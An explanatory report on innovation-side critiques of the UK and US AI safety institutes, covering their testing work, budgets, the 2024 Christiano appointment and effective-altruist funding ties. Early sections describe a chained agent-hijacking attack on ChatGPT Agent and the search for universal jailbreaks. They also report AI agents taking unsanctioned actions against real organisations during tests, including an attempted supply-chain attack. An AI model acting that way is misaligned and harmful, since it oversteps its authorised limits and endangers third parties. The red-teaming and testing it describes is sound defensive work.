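# Are AI safety institutes ideologically captured or unnecessary? The innovation-side critiques and their evidence

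## What are AI safety institutes, and what do their innovation-side critics object to?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them, usually without power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded one in November 2023. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Both institutes work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of their testing examines national security risks, such as whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon.

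Neither institute still has "safety" in its name. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or the US center) four months later and has since changed its name again.

Some critics think the institutes are too weak to protect anyone. Those who put innovation first argue instead that the institutes brought the beliefs of one movement, effective altruism, into government, and that safety testing slows an industry in which their country needs to lead. Some of them add that other agencies could already do the useful part of the work.

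### How a test works

The US and UK governments both tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product released in July 2025 that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US center used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version and found two vulnerabilities. Both seemed unusable at first because of other protections in the product. The testers then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which text planted where the agent will read it makes the agent serve the attacker. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the machines the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The center reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

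UK AISI worked on a different problem. In May, before the release, it had started testing whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop someone from using its models for biological harm. OpenAI gave the testers access that customers don't have, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model without certain guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards that work across a range of forbidden requests. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week, filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and tested again as OpenAI made repairs. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that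 OpenAI would probably have closed the account.

This is a developer's account of its own good conduct. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of the danger to the public, since no real attacker has that kind of access. But the sequence is clear enough. The developer gives the testers access to the system, the testers attack it, and the developer fixes the flaws they find. The government also learns the results, because the testers are its staff.

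Testers also measure what a model can do without restrictions. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full breach requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. A second test used 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

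The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for tripping alarms, so success there shows that a model threatens small, weakly protected systems but doesn't show how it would perform against a well-guarded one. The testers ran the American models with their safeguards disabled, which is very hard for outsiders to do without the developer's help.

Such tests carry risks themselves. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *Updates on AISI's work* includes that incident report and a later study of why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems depend on). It also includes much work unrelated to weapons or hacking, such as studies of voters who ask chatbots about politics and of productivity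 in office work.

### What the institutes cannot do

Neither body can block a release or fine anyone. Developers take part by voluntary agreement. OpenAI was among the first to sign with both governments. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing models before their public release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit models for assessment before release but does not require it.

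Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, the American center. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. Transformer is a news outlet with a stake in this argument, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose links to the institutes are part of the dispute. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, spends mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

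Other parts of the US government can stop a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The US center is part of that department and seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. But Transformer reported that the decision resulted from a contest among people with influence over the president, and that the center's evaluations had little effect on it. UK AISI also lacks formal power but, according to Transformer, has more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the US center.

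### Names and dates

The US body:

- November 2023: the Commerce Department founds the US AI Safety Institute within NIST.
- November 2024: the US and UK institutes publish their first joint pre-deployment test, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- April 2026: the White House removes the center's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job.
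- By 12 October 2026: the center has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI.

The UK body:

- November 2023: the government founds the AI Safety Institute, which begins to evaluate frontier systems.
- April 2024: the UK and US institutes agree to test models jointly.
- February 2025: the institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- December 2025: it publishes its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on two years of testing.
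- September 2026: it reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The second American renaming came after Trump signed an order in late September 2026 directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The agency's general page on AI, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the center's new name on 12 October. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks that Lutnick set in June 2025, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

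### Money and staff

Published figures for the US center's budget differ because some include a loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the budget at $10m a year, about one-eighth of the British one, counting only the yearly allocation. Transformer puts it at about $15m this year and says that UK AISI has almost six times as much. Transformer's figure includes half of a $10m loan that the center draws over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The two outlets roughly agree about Britain, since their ratios imply British budgets of about $80m and a little under $90m. The $10m figure is the better measure of what the US center can rely on from year to year.

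Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US center. UK AISI grew quickly early on and had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. The US center has lost staff, and the head of NIST is also its acting director. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, reports that the center's staff now answer informally to a White House office.

The same Associated Press story goes too far in saying that the center has stopped publishing its research. NIST's news list includes an item from the center, under its newest name, on preparing for incidents in training and testing. Transformer dates a halt in the center's model assessments to June 2026, but the Kimi K3 assessment appeared on 23 July, and NIST has also posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out in mid-June. Both models are Chinese, so the halt may have mainly affected reports on American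 ones.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and "doomers"

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose adherents use evidence and reasoning to decide where their money and careers will do the most good. Some have funded malaria nets, while others give priority to catastrophic risks from AI. The critics are referring to this second group.

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Effective altruists are divided on it. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that future people count, that there could be very many of them, and that people alive now can make their lives better or worse. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so by this reasoning even a small reduction in the probability of extinction is worth a great deal. Critics object that this reasoning lets guesses about the distant future outweigh present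 harms and benefits, and that an official who accepts it could justify almost any restriction on a new technology.

"Doomer" is a hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People given the label usually say they work on AI safety or catastrophic risk. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that concern with AI risk had developed into a cult.

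The three terms don't refer to a single group of people, though critics often use them that way. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and few would call all three men effective altruists. An official who fears an AI catastrophe may have come to that view through effective altruism or through years of building AI models.

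### The critics and their charges

The critics are Republican legislators, Trump administration officials, technology investors and free-market think tanks. These groups overlap; David Sacks, for example, is a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until earlier in 2026.

The critics disagree about the remedy. Some would abolish the institutes, while Lutnick chose to redirect his. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then announced a body that would keep testing models. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same" as before. Some Republicans in Congress want to enlarge it. One of them, Jay Obernolte, has drafted a bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would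 authorise $100m for it, and a narrower bill before the House Science Committee would write its role into law and allow it $20m.

The complaints need separate tests because they call for different remedies. If other agencies already do an institute's work, that is a reason to close it, but if the wrong people run it, replacing them would be enough.

| Charge | What would support it | What would count against it |
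|---|---|---|
| Captured staff: people from the EA movement hold the key posts because of that connection | Managers passed over equally qualified outsiders for candidates with EA ties | Managers hired from the few people with experience of frontier models, whatever their beliefs |
| Captured agenda: the tests follow the movement's priorities | Testers spent heavily on scenarios that neither the mandate nor the evidence called for | Security officials of both parties asked for the same tests, and the tests outlasted a change of government |
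| Censorship: the US institute helped to suppress lawful speech | Records show staff pressing a developer to change lawful political or factual output | Agreements, guidance and test reports keep to matters such as hacking and weapons |
| Duplication: existing agencies already do the job | Another agency tests the same models for the same risks with equal skill and access | Other agencies depend on the institute's results |
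| Delay: government testing holds up releases | A developer postponed a dated release because testers had not finished | Developers released on schedule, with testing complete or still under way |
| A path to licensing: voluntary tests turn into compulsory permission | A law or order makes the institute's approval a condition of release | Testing goes on for years with no such condition, or the push for one comes from elsewhere |
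| Discouraged innovation: the institutes deter investment or favour large firms | Investment or entry by small firms fell, for reasons that lead back to the institutes | Developers large and small seek out the testing and keep building |

Ideological capture is the hardest of these objections to establish. It means that one movement's beliefs have shifted a public body's agenda or findings beyond what its mandate and the evidence support, so a list of employees with EA connections cannot prove it. Paul Christiano, whose appointment to the US institute set off a dispute in 2024, had led work at OpenAI on model alignment (making models act as their designers intend). Defenders can cite that experience to justify the same appointment that critics attribute to his beliefs.

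In the strict sense, "licensing" means that nobody may train or release a model without government permission. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have the center license outside auditors and would require frontier companies to hire one, though not to follow the auditor's advice. Critics may fairly object to this as regulation, but the draft would not require companies to get a permit for any model.

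Some of the charges are also hard to reconcile. A critic who calls the US center too weak to be worth its $10m cannot easily add that it slowed the industry, unless it did so through informal pressure. That is possible, because a company that wants contracts or goodwill may wait for testers who have no power to make it wait, and may soften a chatbot's answers after a hint from an official. Americans call it jawboning when officials informally pressure companies to restrict speech. Informal pressure leaves fewer documents than a formal order, so the lack of an order does not by itself clear the institutes of causing delay or censorship.

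## What happened in the 2024 dispute over appointments to the US institute?

Much of the argument that safety institute staff are ideologically captured goes back to a March 2024 story in VentureBeat, a technology news site. At least two anonymous sources told the site that staff members and scientists at NIST were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher with ties to effective altruism, to an important post at the new US institute. VentureBeat called this a revolt in its headline. The Commerce Department appointed Christiano the following month.

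One source said that the government had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known until that day. VentureBeat reported that the choice came directly from Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, but gave no source for this. The institute was barely running at the time. That same day, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer announced up to $10m to establish it. House Science Committee members from both parties had written to NIST in December to complain about secrecy around its planned grants.

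### The objection and Kaushik's reply

According to VentureBeat, NIST employees feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. The article quoted none of them, so their reasoning is partly guesswork, but the nature of the agency suggests what it was. NIST lists "rigorous traceability" among its core competencies. A measurement is traceable if anyone can follow it back through a documented series of calibrations to a reference standard. For example, a laboratory checks its thermometer against a better one, which somebody has checked against a national standard.

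No such standard exists for how much a chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent. The result depends on what the testers ask, how long they keep trying and what they count as help. A tester who expects a catastrophe may try for longer and give more weight to the worst reply. A tester's beliefs can therefore affect the result more than they would in calibrating a thermometer, even if the tester is honest.

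VentureBeat also repeated the common complaint that effective altruists neglect present harms such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity problems. People who make that complaint often want closer scrutiny of AI companies. Nobody in the story objected that the institute would delay releases or burden developers, so innovation-side critics who cite the episode are relying on people who objected for different reasons.

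Divyansh Kaushik, then at the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, defended the appointment but agreed with the scientists on some points. He told VentureBeat that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI assigned NIST and the institute specific tasks, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for them. He also thought quick hiring was worth celebrating because the order set tight deadlines.

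But Kaushik said he understood the scientists' apprehension, because NIST's research had always been methodical and well grounded, and the agency now had to set up a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks" from general-purpose models. He wanted Commerce's leaders to ensure that appointments stayed true to NIST's mission and methods. If some appointments led its best scientists to quit, he hoped Raimondo would weigh the loss and reconsider.

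"Extremely qualified" overstates Christiano's credentials if it means expertise in weapons. He trained in mathematics and computer science. He knew how to test what a model can do, but chemists and biologists are also needed to judge whether its answers would help someone build a weapon. Kaushik's point about the executive order is stronger, because the order had already given the institute this work, and a more conventional appointee would have had no reference standard either.

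### The April appointments

Raimondo announced five appointments on 16 April 2024. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Christiano became head of AI safety. He was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that matter to national security, and to advise on how to run such tests and reduce the risks identified.

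The other four had more conventional careers for a government body:

- Adam Russell, chief vision officer, was a social anthropologist who had spent over a decade managing programmes at DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies of the US military and the intelligence services.
- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, had helped run the Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration.
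- Rob Reich, senior adviser, was a Stanford political scientist who would deal with civil society groups.
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, came from the White House science office and had earlier worked on NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

They joined the director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, who had both been appointed in February. The institute's leaders did not all come from one movement. But Christiano had the most direct responsibility for the tests, and his colleagues' backgrounds don't resolve a complaint about him. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, welcomed all five as people who would help establish "the measurement science" behind trustworthy AI. Her public endorsement appeared in her own department's press release, where she was unlikely to object to the appointments.

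### Christiano's record

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form, people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that score well on those predictions. Researchers developed the method to make models behave as people want. Companies have since used it to turn raw language models into chatbots that people will pay for, so Christiano's work on it counts against any portrayal of him as an enemy of AI development.

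He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of aligning AI systems with human interests. There he started a project to test frontier models independently of their developers, which later became part of a separate nonprofit, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). The institute needed someone to do much the same job inside government, and by April 2024 very few people anywhere had done it.

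He also had ties to effective altruism. AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI alignment, introduced him as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and an associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group known for its work on extinction risks. But his reputation extended beyond that circle. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI Interim Report* lists him as a senior adviser alongside academic computer scientists such as Thomas Dietterich and Edward Felten, and notes that he contributed before he took the American post.

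### The "50 percent" figure

Press coverage of the appointment dwelt on how likely Christiano thought a disaster was. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that he had been called a former AI doomer and quoted him as giving "a 50/50 chance of doom" on a podcast the year before. Bankless, apparently that podcast, summarised his view on its own page as a 10–20% chance that misaligned AI leads to catastrophe. Both numbers can be fair reports of one interview, because they are estimates of different things.

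Christiano had tried to prevent this confusion by publishing separate estimates in 2023. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduced them:

| Outcome | Probability | What makes up the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
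| Humanity irreversibly "messed up our future" within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | The 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

The 46% is the closest written counterpart to the "50 percent" in the press coverage. It covers the ten years after somebody builds "powerful AI", by which Christiano meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The figure also includes futures in which most people survive, and Christiano put the chance that most humans die at less than half of it, though people who hear "a 50% chance of doom" will probably think of extinction.

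He warned readers that the numbers were best guesses and that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. He advised against deferring to any of his estimates, even the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build, which was the only one he considered related to his day job.

The conditions correct the headline, but his views are still not moderate. It is extraordinary for a government tester to believe there is a one-in-five chance that most people will die, and critics may reasonably ask whether that belief influenced his work. They could look for the answer in his tests, since a list of his beliefs can't provide it.

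Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, again describing these estimates as subjective beliefs. They look lower than his earlier ones, but they count from a fixed date and include the chance that nobody builds such AI in time. He also wrote that developers should slow down if necessary and that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. Innovation-side critics can cite this statement, rather than a podcast clip, to show that they disagree with him about policy.

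### How well the report holds up

VentureBeat said its sources had "direct knowledge of the situation", which doesn't establish that they worked at NIST. They could have been NIST scientists, officials elsewhere in the Commerce Department or outsiders whom scientists had confided in. A reporter might use vague wording to protect any of these sources, so it doesn't count against the story, but it does make the sources' motives hard to judge.

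The scale of the protest is just as unclear. VentureBeat did not say how many people were threatening to resign, and its wording could describe a handful or a large group. "Revolt" is a strong word for an unspecified number of people, especially in an agency with thousands of employees. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not responded to requests for comment when the story appeared.

The sources knew that Christiano was about to get the post before the government announced it, so at least one of them probably had good access. Other parts of the account have weaker support. The claim about rushed hiring came from one person. Raimondo's later announcement fits the claim that she had picked Christiano herself, but she announced the other four appointments in the same way. Kaushik's sympathy for the scientists doesn't confirm the threats, because he was responding to what a reporter had told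 him.

Nobody seems to have resigned publicly over the appointment, although a scientist could have left without giving a reason. VentureBeat also seems to be the only source for the reported threats. Most likely, some people in or near NIST objected strongly, and the headline made their protest sound larger than the evidence supported.

Even if every detail of VentureBeat's report is true, it shows only that colleagues feared bias, not that managers hired Christiano for his beliefs or that he skewed a test. VentureBeat named no better-qualified candidate whom the institute had passed over, and it published the report before Christiano had tested anything for the government.

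### Ethics rules and Christiano's present role

NIST's staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), identifies Christiano as a federal employee, so federal ethics rules applied to him. Those rules bar employees from taking part in government decisions that would affect their own finances. They also generally require employees to stay out of matters involving an organisation they worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless the agency gives permission. The one-year rule would have covered Christiano's own nonprofit but not OpenAI, which he left in 2021. The April 2024 announcement listed no recusals.

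Such rules deal with money and employers, but the NIST objectors were worried about a philosophy. Only a recusal that kept Christiano away from the tests entirely could have settled that concern.

He stayed at the institute after the government changed in 2025 and the institute became the US center. His title changed at some point. Transformer still called him head of AI safety in July 2026, but when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board that September, it described him as a senior technical adviser at the center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to his government service in the past tense, but the Foundation used the present tense in its announcement and promised that he would recuse himself in his role as adviser, which would make little sense if he had left.

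The Trump administration kept Christiano, the focus of the effective-altruism dispute, for more than a year and a half, though it removed Collin Burns from the center's top post within days. Officials may have valued Christiano's skills or may not have made his departure a priority.

Christiano's board seat creates a more ordinary conflict of interest than the one that alarmed people in 2024. He sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He also advises a government body that tests OpenAI's models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. This broad recusal takes him out of the work the government originally hired him to do. The remaining concern is a company's influence on its tester, which would arise whatever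 Christiano believed about the long-run future.

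## How closely were effective-altruist funders connected to the institutes?

Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy before he joined the US institute, but critics base their case about outside influence more on money than on him. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* argues that Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has long done research for the US government, that RAND helped shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and that NIST then created the institute under that order.

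There is some evidence for each step, but no proof that the money changed RAND's advice or the institute's work. Most of the other American ties that critics cite are to Congress, the White House or think tanks, but the British institute's early ties were closer.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* started much of the argument in October 2023. Its figures and later ones from the Washington Examiner and the funders show where the money went. Some of it came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

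| Recipient | Reported gifts | Closest known tie to a safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in policy jobs | $2.9m to start; $11.8m in 2023 | Fellows at the Commerce Department, in mostly unnamed offices |
| RAND | $15.5m in 2023; at least $8.5m in 2024 | Helped to draft the order that gave NIST its AI safety work |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University | $97m from 2019 to 2021 | Two of its leaders joined the White House before the institute existed |
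| Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group | $5.2m in 2022 | Early partner of the British taskforce that became UK AISI |

The funders also had ties to companies whose models the institutes test. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30m in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124m investment in Anthropic in 2021. When Politico published its story, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had just joined the trust that oversees the company.

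Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the OpenAI grant had bought no shares and that the officer had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit back into his philanthropy. These answers address personal enrichment, but a funder can also favour a company because it trusts the people who run it.

### The Horizon fellowships

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes Horizon's main programme as training people with technical expertise and helping them find one- or two-year policy posts. Horizon can pay fellows in government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, which lets an outside organisation lend someone to a federal agency, often while still paying their salary.

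By October 2023, Politico had found current or former fellows at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and senators who were writing AI legislation. Politico reported none at NIST.

Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later added the Commerce Department to the list of placements. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) also lists that department among past placements. But Commerce includes the Census Bureau and the weather service as well as NIST. The one Commerce fellow whose work the Examiner described was at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Another fellow may have worked at the institute, but these lists are too vague to tell.

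Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Levine said that Open Philanthropy played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Applicants could reasonably have concluded that sharing the funder's concerns would help them.

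The placements look bipartisan. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation also recruited fellows. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. His objection to the arrangement applies whatever the fellows believe. The rule is sensible, but it would also affect many people with no connection to effective altruism. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* counted at least 24 people in federal agencies who had arrived through a programme linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

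### RAND and Biden's executive order

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5m for research on AI risks in April 2023 and $10m for biosecurity in May. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion. He had long wanted effective altruists to enter government. In a 2017 speech quoted in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, he told a gathering of them that government posts offered "low-hanging fruit" and that even "fairly junior positions" could bring great influence. RAND told Fox that his interest was in encouraging talented young people to enter public service.

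RAND's work on the executive order is the most important American tie. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the evidence in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, he wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on section 4. That section directed NIST to develop AI safety standards and required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

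RAND described a smaller role. According to Cruz's letter, a spokesperson first said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 RAND told Fox that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, though its researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny had told his staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". Matheny's statement and RAND's denial could both be true if he left the drafting to colleagues. Even by RAND's account, an organisation that had received Open Philanthropy money helped inform the order that set NIST's work on AI safety.

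It is harder to show that the money affected the advice. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House before they joined RAND, so officials already knew them and probably their views. Open Philanthropy may have just paid for more work by people who already agreed with it. The order's match with Alstott's testimony is also weak evidence, because he testified less than six weeks before Biden signed it and may have been recommending to senators what the White House already planned to do.

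Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024) records another gift of $2.5m for a training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024) lists a further $6m in August 2024.

RAND also commented on the US institute's draft guidance about the misuse of AI models. *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* asked for more specific recommendations on bounty programmes, threat profiles and risk thresholds. It acknowledged funding from "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming them. Anyone could comment and NIST could ignore what they sent, so commenting gave RAND no special power. Still, naming the donors would have let readers judge the connection.

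### The House Science Committee's letter

RAND may also have come close to receiving money from NIST. On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told aides of the House Science Committee that the agency planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. A committee spokeswoman said NIST had held no apparent competition and issued no public notice. The agency did not mention the plan at a public session about the institute on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December.

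In *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Politico identified RAND as one of the two groups, citing an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company, both anonymous. The committee's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny what they said.

Six members of the committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST on 14 December. They complained about secrecy and weak research, but did not name the planned recipients or mention effective altruism. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) quotes them as saying that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about its scope and definitions. In a footnote, they cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

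The members also wrote that they had long supported NIST's work on trustworthy AI. They wanted NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other recipients of federal research money, and warned that developing good tests for language models could take years. Ten weeks later three of the six, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, asked for an additional $10m to establish the institute, according to Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Critics who want to abolish the institute can cite the letter's points about method, but its signers don't support abolition.

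The claim that the committee objected to RAND's links with Open Philanthropy comes from Politico's two anonymous sources. Some members or aides may well have felt that way, but one of the sources worked for a large technology company and may have had other reasons to oppose the award.

NIST told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". There is no public sign that it made the RAND award, though a small research agreement could easily have gone unnoticed. In September 2024 NIST did give $6m to Carnegie Mellon University for a joint centre on testing AI. It also advertised for possible contractors to help the institute test models' abilities in software engineering and AI research.

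Outside groups continued to work on the tests after Trump took office. Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA* lists an August 2025 agreement with SecureBio, a Massachusetts contractor, worth up to $3m, of which NIST had committed about $332,000. The Texas company Signature Science (2025) announced a similar agreement that October. The Trump administration chose SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and gave the same kind of work to a commercial firm. Both facts weigh against seeing the choice of SecureBio as a sign of effective altruism's influence, as critics might because many effective altruists give priority to preventing engineered pandemics.

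### Cruz's questions about borrowed staff

On 1 July 2024, two months before he wrote to RAND, Cruz sent letters about staffing to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. He asked how agencies had met the order's deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI work, and suspected that outside organisations had lent them staff. In the letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he also suggested that agencies might have paused other projects or given existing employees extra duties.

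Cruz's evidence came from the press. The most relevant item was a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. Cruz did not identify any borrowed employee at the institute, and he named Christiano only for his past work at OpenAI.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* made the accusation sound broader than the evidence supported. Open Philanthropy is a funder, not a technology company, and Cruz cited no case of OpenAI or Anthropic paying a government salary.

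Cruz's questions were more useful than his evidence. He asked Commerce to list everyone who worked there on an IPA assignment or a similar arrangement, with each person's office, duties and written agreement, which would show whether any Horizon fellow had worked at the institute. He wrote that Commerce had not answered his staff's earlier inquiries, and he set a deadline of 15 July.

The Washington Examiner wrote about the letters again in April 2026 and reported no answer from any agency. Cruz's office did not respond to its request for comment. Even if Commerce refused to answer him under Biden, he has had a better chance of getting an answer since January 2025, when he became the committee's chairman and his party took over the department.

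Cruz was right that the government kept poor records. Axios' *Scoop* on the letters cites a 2022 warning from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the federal personnel office did not know how often agencies used IPA assignments. The auditor also saw advantages in them. These assignments are routine at some science agencies. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) website, Cruz noted that the foundation had requested money to help support 1,630 of them.

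### Matheny and Buchanan at the White House

The best-documented IPA case took place at the White House, before the institute existed. Matheny served there from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to show how he brought in Ben Buchanan to work on AI policy. Matheny had founded CSET, which then depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, and Buchanan had directed its work on AI and cybersecurity.

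Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. An outside employer can therefore pay an official on an IPA assignment without a donor funding the official's time.

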